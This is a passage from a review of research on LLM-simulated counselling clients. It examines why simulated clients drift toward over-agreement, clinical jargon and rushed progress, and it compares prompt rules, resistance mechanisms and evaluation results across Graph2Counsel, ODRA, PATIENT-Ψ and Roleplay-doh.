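Separating the speakers may not prevent drift if both are still models. *SPASM* (2026) addresses long dialogues in which two models confuse their roles or echo each other. It relabels the transcript for each model so that the model's own lines and its partner's are always clearly marked. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. Tests with a model as counsellor may therefore produce more drift than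 a trainee would encounter.

Shared authorship can't fully explain the drift, because people report the same problems after live sessions. The trainees who practised with Omar, the simulated student client in the study by Akkurt and colleagues, wrote all the counsellor's lines themselves and still found him too agreeable.

### Whether newer models drift less

The Adaptive Virtual Patient paper argues that better models will probably not solve the problem, partly because "stronger LLMs are typically more cooperative". It reasons that an assistant engages by default with whatever the user brings up, so holding back goes against its default behaviour. The paper presents no data for this claim. It tests only GPT-4o-mini and acknowledges that some of its results may change with other models.

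Liu and colleagues' results fit the claim in one respect. They gave several models from 2025 the same descriptions of resistant and cooperative behaviour, then had them answer fixed counsellor lines from 100 sessions. GPT-5.1 resisted in 36% of its turns, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B in 45%. However, the published scores imply that clients in the reference transcripts resisted in about 34% of turns, so GPT-5.1 was closer to the target. Its resistant replies were also more often appropriate to the moment (59%, compared with 37% for Qwen3-8B).

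On this evidence, the stronger model was both more cooperative and more realistic. The reference transcripts are an imperfect standard because they are real conversations that DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote to add resistance. The prompt also described five kinds of resistance in detail, so the test gives little evidence of how these models behave when nobody asks them to resist.

In Hoang and colleagues' comparison, model size had no consistent effect on how quickly simulated clients progressed. The larger gpt-oss model ranked below the smaller one overall, mainly because its vocabulary was further from that of the human clients. However, its pace of therapeutic progress and change in mood were slightly closer to theirs in both simulator designs. Which of the two Llama models had the more realistic pace depended on the design.

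Other recent studies, which measure different things, show that newer or larger models do not reliably behave better. In *The Average Patient*, larger models from the same family did not consistently produce more varied patients, and none of the 52 configurations tested reached more than 57% of the variation among real people. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested whether 23 models kept their own assistant character in long coding sessions. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how far it drifted. Some models changed almost immediately and one barely changed at all, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

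The smoking study by Zhu and colleagues is still the most direct evidence on a recent model. It did not compare GPT-5.2 with an older model, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk.

There appears to be no published test of over-agreement or pace in counselling sessions where the client runs on a model released in 2026. One reason is that researchers keep using older models so they can compare their results with earlier work. Sabour and colleagues, writing in August 2026, ran all their simulated clients on GPT-4o for this reason.

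## Guidelines and pitfall lists for written sessions

The most direct remedy for drift is to tell the model how a client should behave. Mandal and colleagues included many such rules in the prompts for Graph2Counsel, their system that used GPT-4o to write 760 counselling scripts. They wrote the rules in response to faults in early drafts.

In early versions, clients used advanced clinical terms. Clinicians who read small pilot samples added that clients agreed too easily, counsellors rushed through the session and the dialogue sounded mechanical. The clinical terms had already appeared in the client profiles, which the model wrote from diagrams of real patients' thoughts and behaviour. Mandal and colleagues therefore told the model to write each profile as the client's own account, in everyday words. They later rated 97 of 100 profiles as realistic.

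The prompt for the sessions contains five global constraints, 12 guidelines for the counsellor, six for the client, a list of pitfalls, and part of an example session to show the right pace. Because one model writes both speakers' lines, the counsellor's rules also affect the client. For instance, a counsellor who is told not to hurry gives the client fewer chances to agree.

### Rules for each kind of drift

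The guideline on clinical fluency requires the client to use everyday language and forbids self-diagnosis and professional terms such as "attachment issues" or "cognitive distortions". The client may still use popular mental health terms from social media and terms that the counsellor has already explained. Both exceptions are realistic, but the first makes the rule hard to apply. People often discuss attachment on social media, so "attachment issues" may be exempt even though the guideline lists it as forbidden.

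Under another guideline, the client should not immediately grasp the counsellor's interpretations or show a deep ability to self-diagnose. A ban on jargon would not prevent this, because a client can still analyse himself in plain words. The counsellor must also suggest any techniques, which discourages the model from having the client propose them.

To keep the session from progressing too fast, the client's early replies must be brief and superficial. The client gives detailed stories only when the counsellor asks for more or invites reflection. Under a global constraint, the session must not move to new topics or conclusions in consecutive turns, and most topics should take several turns and not be resolved immediately. The model should also leave out parts of the diagram that don't fit naturally.

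Human transcripts support the brief start. Qi and Inaba divided sessions into five equal stages and measured the length of the client's messages in each. In KokoroChat, a collection of hour-long text sessions in which trained counsellors played both parts, clients wrote short messages at first, longer ones in the middle and shorter ones again towards the end. Transcripts of filmed face-to-face sessions showed a similar pattern. In most model-written collections, the client's messages got shorter from start to finish.

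Other systems have similar rules. *CATCH* (2025) also tells the client to reveal information gradually, but it requires every reply to stay closely connected to the counsellor's last remark, which leaves little room for a client who resists by changing the subject.

Graph2Counsel's strictest client rule targets over-agreement. When the counsellor offers an interpretation, suggestion, coping strategy or reframe, the client must show at least one of four reactions before agreeing:

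- confusion about what the counsellor means
- scepticism that it would help
- partial resistance, as in "I get what you're saying, but..."
- difficulty seeing how to apply it

The rule forbids the client from agreeing fully in the next turn, with a reply such as "yeah that makes sense". A separate guideline defines ambivalence as feeling pulled in two directions at once and distinguishes it from passive agreement.

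### The pitfall list

The pitfall list covers two errors by the client and two by the counsellor. The client agrees too quickly or is too insightful for a first session. The counsellor jumps to a new topic straight after introducing an idea, or asks the client to suggest a technique.

Each entry names the error and gives a bad snippet of dialogue followed by a good one, and most also explain the correction. A client who agrees too quickly should instead say that they don't understand how the suggestion works, or that it won't help them. An overly insightful client should be more confused about how their problems affect everyday decisions.

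A general rule such as "not overly insightful" could mean many things, but two example versions of the same reply show roughly where the limit lies. However, a model may copy an example's wording along with its idea. It is hard to judge how serious this was in Graph2Counsel, because the published prompt has placeholders in place of the example snippets. Mandal and colleagues did not test the prompt without the list, or with only the good examples.

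### One exchange under the rules

Suppose a simulated client has begun to dread team meetings, and the counsellor asks what brings him in. Without these rules, a model might have him say that he has social anxiety because classmates mocked him at school. The rules forbid both diagnosing himself and explaining the cause so early, so he says, "Work, mostly. I've started dreading the Monday meeting."

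The counsellor asks what happened at the last one. This is a request for detail, so the client can now tell a short story: "They went round the table and I said I had nothing. I did, though. I thought about it all the way home."

The counsellor offers a reframe: "I wonder if the others were too busy with their own updates to notice." The guidelines don't allow the client to answer "That makes sense", but they do allow "Maybe, but my boss looked up", which counts as partial resistance. Under the pacing rule, the conversation then stays on the meeting for several turns.

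Later, the counsellor suggests preparing one sentence to say next Monday. The client must first raise another doubt, perhaps about when he would say it, and can then agree. He can also use the term "mind-reading" if the counsellor has already explained that it means guessing other people's thoughts.

### Compulsory doubt and conflicting lengths

The rules may themselves create the two problems below. Mandal and colleagues do not discuss these problems, which are inferences from the prompt's wording and the paper's two sample sessions.

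If guidelines require the client to express doubt, the doubt could become formulaic. Real clients sometimes accept a suggestion at once, especially a small one. In one sample session, Alex, a simulated client who procrastinates, describes the problem for four replies before the counsellor asks for a manageable first step. In six of the next seven replies, Alex combines some willingness with a reservation, as in "That seems doable, but I'm worried I'll still end up procrastinating." An expert labelled that line realistic resistance, and on its own it is, but six such replies sound like a habit of speech. A trainee would soon learn that such objections go away without special effort.

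The doubt also tends to come too late. The rule requires it before any agreement, but in four of those six replies Alex accepts the idea first. In the other sample, David, a restaurant owner, tells his counsellor "Yeah, it makes sense", almost exactly the forbidden phrase, and only then wonders what he would do with the information. GPT-4o seems to have kept its agreeable reply and added a doubt to the end.

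David also progresses quickly. He first says that his anger comes out of nowhere. Two replies later he realises that his heart races beforehand, and five replies after that he feels a little more relaxed, thanks to a single breathing exercise.

Two excerpts cannot represent the 760 sessions in Graph2Counsel, and the figures for the whole dataset are ambiguous. Mandal and colleagues compared it with three other collections of model-written sessions. Its client turns had the most varied wording on the raw measures, but the least varied after a correction for the amount of text. Neither the raw nor the corrected measures would necessarily detect a repeated "yes, but" if the words around it changed.

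The second problem is that two rules on reply length can conflict. One global constraint requires both speakers to use three to five sentences when they explain experiences, emotions or reflections, while the client's guidelines call for brief replies early on. A counsellor's opening question usually invites the client to describe an experience or emotion, so both rules apply, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority.

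The clients in the two samples mostly keep their replies short, and neither speaks for more than three sentences at a time. But both give three-sentence replies at the start and shorter ones later. This looks more like the steady shortening that Qi and Inaba found in other model-written sessions than the human pattern of opening up in the middle.

### How clinicians ranked the sessions

Four licensed clinicians compared Graph2Counsel with the same three collections. CACTUS consists of scripted CBT sessions. *MAGneT* (2025) is an earlier system by some of the same researchers, in which cooperating models write the two sides in turn. SQPsychConv builds its sessions from questionnaires that real patients completed. For each of 100 Graph2Counsel sessions, Mandal and colleagues found one on a similar problem in each of the other collections. Two clinicians independently ranked each set of four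 sessions from 1 (best) to 4.

| Collection | Specificity | Counsellor competence | Authenticity | Conversational flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Counsel | 1.79 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| SQPsychConv | 1.84 | 1.97 | 2.37 | 2.53 |
| CACTUS | 2.41 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| *MAGneT* | 3.97 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 3.99 |

Graph2Counsel ranked first on every criterion, with its largest leads in authenticity and flow. The four clinicians who did the ranking agreed fairly well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 to 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). But all four co-authored the paper, and clinicians had helped design the rules, so the rankers may have preferred sessions that followed their own advice.

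The authenticity result is also easy to misread. The instructions were to assess how genuine the counsellor was, how warmly they accepted the client and how accurately they understood the client's feelings, not whether the client resembled a real person.

The other criteria add little information about drift. Clients score higher on specificity for giving concrete, personal detail, no matter how early they give it. Flow is more relevant because it includes how natural and human-like the conversation is, but it also includes smoothness, which a hesitant client reduces.

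The comparison also did not test sessions with rules against sessions without them. Clients in CACTUS and MAGneT already had different attitudes to counselling, and MAGneT gave its clients detailed instructions for showing those attitudes. The collections differ too in their profiles, how the sessions were generated and what guided the counsellor, and any of these differences could explain the rankings.

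### Reading ease

Client speech in Graph2Counsel scored 88.2 on Flesch Reading Ease, where higher means easier. The other collections scored between 64.2 (MAGneT) and 87.5 (SQPsychConv). This score does measure the client's own words, and the result fits the rule about everyday language. But the lead over SQPsychConv is tiny, and SQPsychConv's clients are slightly easier to read by a related formula that estimates school grade level.

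Neither formula detects clinical terms. Flesch Reading Ease starts at 206.835, then subtracts 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence and 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. "My core belief is that I am bad" is CBT textbook language, but it scores about 104, which is extremely easy, because its eight words have only nine syllables. "Yesterday afternoon everybody at the office ignored me" is ordinary speech, but it scores about 19 because its eight words have 17 syllables.

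### Automatic scores and the critic

To choose a final design, Mandal and colleagues had GPT-4o judge sessions from different versions of the prompt. Unlike the basic version, some gave the model a list of strategies taken from real counsellors. Others had the model explain each line as it wrote it. In a third group, a second model checked the script against the rules and the first model rewrote it, for up to three rounds.

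Adding the critic as a second check more than doubled the cost and did not significantly improve the judge's scores. The judge scored the counsellor's skill and the working alliance, which is how well counsellor and client get on and agree about the work. It did not score how realistic the client was, so the result doesn't show whether the critic is worth paying for to improve realism. A more resistant client could even lower the alliance score, because several items measure whether the two agree.

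There is a slight hint of this in the results. The Task part of the alliance score reflects whether the client understands and agrees with what they are doing in the session. It fell with every round of criticism for all three types of input. With the diagram alone, it dropped from 5.89 without a critic to 5.74 after three rounds, on a scale from 1 to 7. Perhaps the critic was enforcing the rule about doubt, but the changes are very small, and Mandal and colleagues do not comment on them.

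The larger problem is that every version, including the basic one, contained the guidelines and the pitfall list, so comparing the versions can show what the strategies or the critic added, but not what the rules did. The early drafts could have served as a comparison, but the paper doesn't report how often the clients in them agreed or used clinical terms. A direct test would be to generate sessions from the same diagrams with and without the agreement rule, then count how often the client accepts a suggestion in the next turn.

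The prompt asks for at least 40 turns, which is easy to check. GPT-4o averaged about 40 with most versions of the prompt, but only about 30 when it had to explain each line. With the same prompts, Llama 3.3-70B averaged between 27 and 32, and Qwen2.5-72B between 44 and 52. Models that miss a simple length target may not reliably follow a rule that applies to every suggestion.

### What the clinicians still disliked

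After ranking the sessions, the clinicians described the flaws that remained in the best ones. Many sessions followed the same sequence of check-in, problem, intervention and homework. The speakers' turns were too uniform in length, and clients never rambled. Some clients described their problems in unrealistic detail. Counsellors kept returning to a few techniques, such as testing thoughts against reality, even when others would have fit better.

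Survey respondents mentioned over-agreement only when commenting on the worst sessions. Graph2Counsel usually ranked near the top, so its clients may have agreed less than those in the other collections. This evidence is weak because the respondents did not name the collections they were describing.

The way Mandal and colleagues measured faithfulness to the diagram may explain the complaint about detail. GPT-4o found 91% of the psychological processes from each diagram somewhere in the simulated client's lines. An average diagram has about 11 processes, so around ten appeared in roughly 20 client turns. Mandal and colleagues count this as a success, but it may also mean that the simulated client shows too many processes in one session, although each diagram came from a real session in which the client showed the same patterns.

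One piece of feedback was that chatbots based on the sessions could help train novice therapists, if the aim was good technique rather than strict realism. A realistic client matters more when trainees are practising how to respond to resistance.

### ODRA: resistance as a changing number

A rule that the client must express doubt after every suggestion applies however the session is going. *ODRA* (Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the client's resistance after each counsellor turn. It uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate both sides of a CBT session, writing the client's and counsellor's lines in turn rather than all at once. Two of the researchers also worked on Graph2Counsel.

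The client's prompt bars technical terms and doesn't include Graph2Counsel's exceptions. It describes a client who knows nothing about psychology and thinks in unhelpful ways without having names for them. For instance, a client may say that other people must have thought he was a failure, but not that he tends to do "mind reading".

A separate component, the resistance orchestrator, stores the client's resistance as a number from 0 (fully cooperative) to 1 (highly resistant). A client starts at 0.165, 0.495 or 0.83, depending on whether the profile specifies a positive, neutral or negative attitude. After each counsellor turn, the model playing the client estimates how much the remark changed its resistance, within limits of −0.10 and +0.15. The orchestrator then calculates:

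new resistance = old resistance + change − 0.15 × (old resistance − starting resistance)

The last term pulls the client back towards the starting level, so the effect of one good or bad remark gradually fades.

In one of the paper's examples, a client called Jessica no longer enjoys comic books and thinks talking is pointless. The counsellor asks her to spend a minute noticing whether the conversation still feels circular. The model raises her resistance by 0.02 from 0.9404, and the pull towards her starting level lowers it by 0.0173, leaving it at 0.9431.

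ODRA then chooses among acceptance, hesitation, mild rejection, rejection and ending the session, with probabilities that depend on the client's level of resistance and the conversation. It words the reply using detailed instructions for each range of resistance. Jessica had a 67.5% chance of rejecting the idea and a 2.5% chance of accepting it. ODRA selected rejection, and she called the exercise a waste of time.

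The formula offers some protection against over-agreement. If the model lowered a negative client's resistance slightly too much, by 0.02 after every remark, resistance would level off at about 0.70, still within the resistant range, which begins at 0.66. The protection would fail if the model lowered resistance by the full 0.10 each time. The client would then leave the resistant range after two turns and become cooperative after nine.

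Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues chose the limits and the strength of the pull by testing which settings gave the counsellor the highest skill scores. They did not compare the simulated client's speed of change with that of real clients.

### Tests of ODRA's rules

Unlike Graph2Counsel, ODRA tests a version of its system without the main mechanism, the orchestrator. GPT-4o rated how well the client's behaviour matched the intended resistance on a scale from 0 to 2. The full system scored 1.96, compared with 1.18 for the version without the orchestrator, 1.19 for MAGneT and 0.70 for CACTUS.

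The orchestrator therefore made DeepSeek-V3.2 follow its assigned attitude much more closely. The judge compared each simulated client with ODRA's own target, so this result doesn't show that real clients behave the same way. The judge also gave a perfect 2.00 for realism with and without the orchestrator, so those scores can't show whether it made the clients more realistic.

The counsellor looked less skilled when the orchestrator was on. On a scale from 0 to 6, the score for focus fell from 5.50 to 4.20, and the score for strategy fell from 5.36 to 4.09. Mandal and colleagues used the same skill scale to choose their final prompt, but such a scale can favour a prompt that makes the client easier to counsel.

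Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues also removed one part at a time from the instructions for each attitude. The match with the intended resistance stayed at 1.96 without the list of things the client should not do, rose to 1.97 without the examples and fell to 1.95 without the rules for fine adjustments. None of these parts seems necessary on its own, perhaps because they overlap or because ODRA has already set whether the client will accept or reject the idea. Graph2Counsel has no such step, so its pitfall list may matter more.

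Three licensed psychologists, who did not know which system had produced each session, also ranked ODRA against CACTUS and MAGneT, this time on criteria that covered the client. On over-agreement, ODRA had an average rank of 1.25, where 1 is best, compared with 2.06 for MAGneT and 2.69 for CACTUS. ODRA led clearly, though this was its weakest result among the ranked items. The psychologists did not rank the version without the orchestrator, so we cannot tell from their rankings how much it contributed. Length may also have helped ODRA, whose sessions averaged about 64 turns, against 42 for MAGneT and 24 for CACTUS. The clinicians who worked on Graph2Counsel had preferred longer sessions in early comparisons.

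The client's basic prompt bans technical terms, but no test isolated the effect of this ban. The nearest evidence is ODRA's average rank of 1.08 on a criterion called real-world behaviour, which required clients to show their distorted thinking through their stories without naming it. The criterion also covered emotions and confusion, so the rank cannot be attributed to the ban alone.

One sample session shows the limits of such a ban. Trent, a client with a positive attitude, explains that he looked at his phone during an awkward chat "as a way to cope" and was not trying to be weird. He uses no technical terms, but he has produced the balanced thought that a CBT counsellor hopes for. Under ODRA's instructions, positive clients should be comfortable with reflection, and the client prompt has no equivalent of Graph2Counsel's rule against too much insight.

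### Other ways to control the pace

*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) gives the client a specific reason to resist. In a minor rupture, the prompt names something the counsellor said that hurt the client a little. The client still answers, but less fully, and doesn't explain why. In a more serious rupture, the client refuses to engage with the question, and trust returns only gradually. The counsellor therefore has something to discover and repair. Graph2Counsel's client, by contrast, must object even to a well-timed suggestion.

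Qi and Inaba control the pace of a session by planning it in advance. Before one model expands a short dialogue into a full session, a second model sets the order of both speakers' moves, such as a simple answer, hesitation or resistance. The second model learned typical sequences of moves from KokoroChat.

They tested this with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much newer model than GPT-4o, and had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the results. For one set of dialogues, the average score out of 5 was 2.49 without a plan, 3.56 with a plan made for a different dialogue and 4.28 with the right plan. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having any plan at all. The judges scored the completeness of the session, the quality of the counselling and how well the client participated and collaborated, so a client who cooperated too readily would probably not have lost points.

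## Rules written by counsellors for live role-play

Researchers began writing guidelines for live role-play before most systems for written sessions existed. At first they watched clinicians talk to a simulated patient, noted what sounded wrong and changed the prompt themselves. In later systems, counsellors produce the rules directly by making one complaint at a time. These later studies also compare the same client with and without its rules, which studies of written sessions rarely do.

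### Asking ChatGPT for a reluctant patient

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, worked with seven psychiatrists to simulate patients with depression on GPT-3.5, for diagnostic interviews rather than counselling. Their first prompt gave the model the role of a patient and a list of symptoms, and told it to mention only one symptom per reply.

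The psychiatrists found it hard to define a realistic patient in advance, so Chen and colleagues let them talk to this version and explain what was wrong with it. The psychiatrists said the patient was too calm, polite and cooperative, and that it described its symptoms in the formal language of a diagnostic manual. Real patients may refuse to talk, or play down their symptoms to avoid being a burden.

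The second prompt added three instructions. The patient should describe symptoms vaguely, in everyday words and through life experiences; its emotions could fluctuate; and it should doubt that doctors can help and be slow to reveal some feelings. These instructions had a clear effect only in the first few rounds. Chen and colleagues therefore had the program attach a hidden note to each new message from the psychiatrist, with keywords such as colloquial language, low mood and brief answers, and remove it after the patient replied. Leins and colleagues later found that short reminders slowed the drift of 2026 models but did not stop it.

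Eleven psychiatrists who had not helped with the prompts talked to both versions and rated them from 1 to 4. The average rating rose from 1.93 to 2.21 for overall realism and from 1.57 to 2.21 for the way the patient expressed itself. Both averages for the new version were still below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Each psychiatrist also had to give the two versions different scores. If those scores usually differed by one point, the gain in realism means that about 64% of the ratings favoured the new version.

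Chen and colleagues also counted the symptom terms the simulated patient used, a rare direct measure of how clinical its language was. Formal terms such as "fatigue" fell from an average of 7.2 to 3.8, while everyday equivalents such as "worn out" rose from 5.4 to 10.3. Disclosure changed much less. The patient left 12% of its symptoms unmentioned, up from 9%, and 18% of the symptoms it reported were not on its list, up from 15%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style and resistance made the model follow its symptom list less closely.

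The new version had both the instructions and the hidden reminder, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### PATIENT-Ψ and its six styles

For *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 12 clinicians and trainees. The interviewees described clients who argue, ramble, say little, change the subject or tell the therapist what they think the therapist wants to hear. These became five conversational styles: upset, verbose, reserved, tangent and pleasing. A sixth style, plain, is direct and meant to be easier.

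The trainee chooses a style for the simulated client, and the program adds its description to a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt also contains one of 106 CBT profiles written by two clinical psychologists. A reserved client gives short or evasive answers and needs encouragement. A pleasing client readily agrees with the therapist, even without understanding. This is one of six styles, and the prompt has to prevent over-agreement in the other five. Under further guidelines, the client should hesitate and pause, approach deeper concerns gradually and use no more than five sentences per reply.

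Twenty experts had two sessions with PATIENT-Ψ and two with plain GPT-4, whose prompt contained little more than a name and a mention of depression and anxiety. They then compared the two on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring PATIENT-Ψ. The average rating for overall resemblance to real patients was 1.3. One expert compared the plain version to "doing therapy with a therapist", and others found it too forthcoming. The experts still preferred plain GPT-4 to traditional practice methods on realism, by 0.7.

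PATIENT-Ψ gained most on conversational style (1.3) and least on unhelpful patterns of thought (0.6), although the client's profile consists mainly of such patterns. The instructions on how to talk may therefore have mattered more than the psychological detail. Checking this would require testing the profiles without the styles, which Wang and colleagues did not do. The experts could also tell the versions apart, because only PATIENT-Ψ offered a choice of styles and showed the client's profile at the end.

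The expert ratings matter here because LLM judges gave the opposite result. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rated plain GPT-4 as the more realistic patient in the experts' conversations. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4 is good at identifying CBT concepts but poor at judging whether a patient sounds real. Such a judge could give a simulated patient a higher rating for clinical fluency.

Making a client's feelings clearer can also make the client less realistic. One expert wanted more emotion words so that trainees could identify the client's feelings from text alone. Another, who worked with people from prisons, said they tend not to use feeling words at all.

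### Turning a complaint into a rule

In both these projects, a researcher had to turn the clinicians' comments into a prompt. Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) built *Roleplay-doh*, a tool that lets counsellors turn their own comments into a prompt without knowing how to write one.

The counsellor describes a client, then chats with GPT-4, which plays that client. After any reply, the counsellor can praise it, criticise it or rewrite it. A language model turns this feedback into a general rule and adds it to the client's prompt. The counsellor can edit the rule, go back one step in the conversation and see how the client answers with the rule in place.

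In an example from the tool's own instructions, a client feels that she is failing people, and the helper tells her that she is capable and energetic. She thanks the helper, agrees that she is a great person and says she feels much better. The criticism is that she agrees too quickly, since cheerful comments don't work at once. Under the resulting rule, the client should respond to encouragement with hesitation and doubt that it means much.

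This rule is broader than the complaint, because it applies whenever anyone encourages the client. The counsellor doesn't have to correct the same fault repeatedly, but the model has to detect encouragement every time. Counsellors had to edit 11.4% of the rules by hand. Some also found it hard to turn a comment on one sentence into a general instruction.

Louie and colleagues also changed the basic prompt. GPT-4 sometimes answered as an AI assistant when told to be the patient, but did so less often when asked to write the patient's next line in a conversation.

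### What 25 counsellors asked for

For the main study, Louie and colleagues recruited 25 people with counselling experience, from peer supporters to licensed therapists. Counsellors in a pilot were unsure what "realistic" meant because they had met so many kinds of client, so each participant in the main study recreated one difficult client from their past.

The counsellors first wrote a description of a client and talked to the simulated client for ten minutes without rules. Some had described the client as "reluctant" or "not talkative", but GPT-4 did not behave that way. The counsellors found these clients too articulate, too ready to share and too willing to accept help. One objected that patients show hopelessness in how they speak rather than announcing it. Describing the character was evidently not enough to produce the desired behaviour, even when the description named it.

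The counsellors then spent 30 minutes with the same client and added rules as they talked. They produced 123 in all, between one and ten per client. Louie and colleagues grouped them by theme:

| What the rules asked for | Clients with such a rule (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Show emotions in detail, with examples | 19 |
| Keep replies concise and don't share too much | 14 |
| Be mistrustful or hesitant about seeking help at first | 14 |
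| Look for solutions and show insight over time | 12 |
| Be less self-aware and more disorganised | 9 |
| Use everyday, realistic language | 7 |
| Share feelings without looking for solutions | 3 |

Several of these themes conflict. A client can't easily be both concise and disorganised, or both seek solutions and avoid them. These conflicts are mostly reasonable, because each counsellor was describing a different person.

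The 12 clients who look for solutions are the most surprising, because one of their rules is to offer reflective insights and propose practical steps. In a first session, this would count as drift under Graph2Counsel's guidelines. But some real clients do behave this way, and some counsellors evidently wanted more of it from GPT-4, so banning insight for every simulated client would make these ones less accurate.

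Rules written for a single client also conflicted. In the pilot, one client, a lonely office worker, had to speak in no more than three short, incomplete sentences. Two other rules required the same client to give more detail about the situation and more context or examples.

The problem gets worse when people reuse the rules without the cases they came from. PatientHub's documentation page for *RoleplayDoh* describes a version of the simulator that picks one rule at random for each reply. By default, it applies the rules to characters from PATIENT-Ψ, even though the rules weren't written for them. One sample entry includes a rule to state the main issue without unnecessary detail, followed by a rule to give more detailed and specific examples. A client following these rules could be terse in one reply and detailed in the next, for no reason a trainee could discover.

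### How much the rules helped

The 25 creators rated their clients on seven-point scales before and after adding rules. Because the creators knew which version had the rules, Louie and colleagues also had five counsellors judge transcripts of both versions in random order, without knowing which was which. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Quality | Creators, no rules | Change with rules | Blinded judges, no rules | Change with rules |
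|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 5.24 | +0.80* | 5.32 | +0.31* |
| Staying in role | 6.32 | +0.08 | 6.29 | +0.09 |
| Resemblance to a real case | 4.80 | +0.76* | 4.91 | +0.49* |
| Challenge | 4.52 | +1.00* | 2.13 | +0.22 |
| Readiness for use in training | 5.16 | +0.64* | 5.05 | +0.39* |
| Would recommend to novices | 5.76 | +0.52* | 5.03 | +0.38* |

The rules made the clients seem more authentic, but the blinded judges saw less than half the improvement that the creators saw. The creators may have seen a larger gain partly because of their own effort, since they always met the client without rules first and then spent half an hour fixing its faults.

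The results for challenge look contradictory because the two groups answered different questions. Creators rated how closely the client reproduced the difficulties of the remembered case. Judges rated whether the client's behaviour made it hard for the counsellor to give support, which is closer to the opposite of over-agreement. The judges' average rating was 2.13 out of 7 without rules and about 2.35 with them, which was not a significant increase. With the rules, the clients sounded more like real people but were still easy to support.

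The rules may have had a somewhat larger effect than the judges' scores suggest, because counsellors added them during the conversation and the early part of a transcript could predate most of them. But the five judges had all created clients themselves, and the number of comparisons implies that each also judged their own client, which they may have recognised.

The judges also disagreed with one another about which version was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.05 to 0.23 for their preferences. Their comments suggest that they noticed the same behaviour but valued it differently. In one case, two judges agreed that the client without rules solved its problems too quickly and that the rules gave the counsellor more to explore, but one of them still preferred the version without rules because they found the version with rules formulaic and robotic.

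The rules also reduced reply length, which can be measured without relying on anyone's judgement. The average fell from 177 tokens to 120, where a token is a word or part of one, and replies became shorter for 21 of the 25 clients. But 120 tokens is roughly 90 words, still far more than the 18 words per message that human clients averaged in Hoang and colleagues' comparison.

### Why GPT-4 broke the rules

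A rule can fail because it describes the wrong behaviour or because the model doesn't follow it. To study the second problem, four of the researchers talked to four clients from the pilot and rated all 276 replies on whether they followed the client's rules and suited the conversation. They rated 55 replies (20%) as moderately satisfactory at best. Only one person rated each reply, so the exact figure is uncertain.

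Louie and colleagues identified three causes. The first was having too many requirements to satisfy at once, either because there were many rules or because one rule had many parts. For example, a single rule required a client to vary sentence length, write complete thoughts, avoid ellipses and figurative language, and use text abbreviations where appropriate. This could happen even with few rules, since three of the four clients had only two to four.

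GPT-4 also misapplied conditional rules. A simulated client that was supposed to hesitate when encouraged might hesitate without encouragement. A trainee would then see resistance unrelated to what they had said.

Other replies broke no rule but sounded odd, such as one that opened with "Hi" in the middle of a conversation. Counsellors are unlikely to write a rule against this until it happens.

### Checking each reply

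After GPT-4 drafts a reply, the repair calls it twice more. In the first call, GPT-4 turns the client's rules into yes/no questions. In the second, it answers them and rewrites the reply if necessary.

Suppose a simulated client, a student with social anxiety, has three rules. She should use short sentences and avoid the word "anxious", hesitate when encouraged, and agree to try an activity if the counsellor suggests one. The counsellor asks what happened when she got to her seminar. GPT-4 drafts this reply: "I'm not sure I deserve that. I got really anxious and went home."

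The first call splits the rule about language into two questions, whether the reply uses short sentences and whether it avoids the word "anxious". The conditional rules become questions that include their conditions, such as whether the counsellor gave encouragement and, if so, whether the client hesitated. GPT-4 can also add up to four questions about relevance or other faults in this reply, but these must not be based on assumptions about the client's personality. A question based on the assumption that a good client is grateful, for example, would bring back the drift that the rules are meant to prevent.

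In the second call, GPT-4 answers each question with yes, no or not applicable. Here the sentences are short, but the word "anxious" fails the check. The rules on encouragement and activities don't apply. The answer to an added question about relevance is also no, because the client has rejected a compliment that nobody gave her. GPT-4 then writes a new reply, perhaps "I stood outside for a bit. Then I went home."

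The instructions for rewriting add that the new reply should show feelings indirectly and should not become longer or more coherent unless a rule requires it. Louie and colleagues split the work into two calls because GPT-4 answered the questions less reliably when the prompt was long.

The researchers tested the repair on 40 turns from the main study, chosen because they contained one of the three kinds of error. Counsellors ranked replies from five versions of the system, and the researchers used the majority view of three raters. The full repair followed the rules better than GPT-4 without any checking in 35% of cases, worse in 5%, and equally well in 60%. It was more consistent with the client's description and the conversation in 35% of cases and less consistent in 10%.

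Awkward replies fell from six of 40 (15%) to one (2.5%). The added questions seem to be responsible, since a version without them still produced 15%. A simpler version that checked and rewrote the reply in a single call mostly tied with no checking on the other measures.

When the counsellors ranked the replies overall, the repair's lead shrank to 30% wins against 15% losses. Following a counsellor's rules more closely does not necessarily make a simulated client better. One rater said that a reply that came third for following the rules felt the most realistic.

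Testing only turns selected for their errors overstates how often a trainee would notice the correction. On 50 randomly chosen turns, the full version won 14% of comparisons on following the rules and 18% overall, and lost 4% on each measure. Nobody found any version's replies awkward. Checking usually made no difference, since all five versions gave exactly the same reply in 34 of the 50 turns.

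The repair also did not remove the counsellors' frustration. In the main study, one counsellor complained that the client "didn't always follow" the feedback. Repeating the complaint only produced another, similar rule. The tool could not merge the two rules or detect that the old one had failed, so the list grew longer, and its length was one of the original causes of failure.

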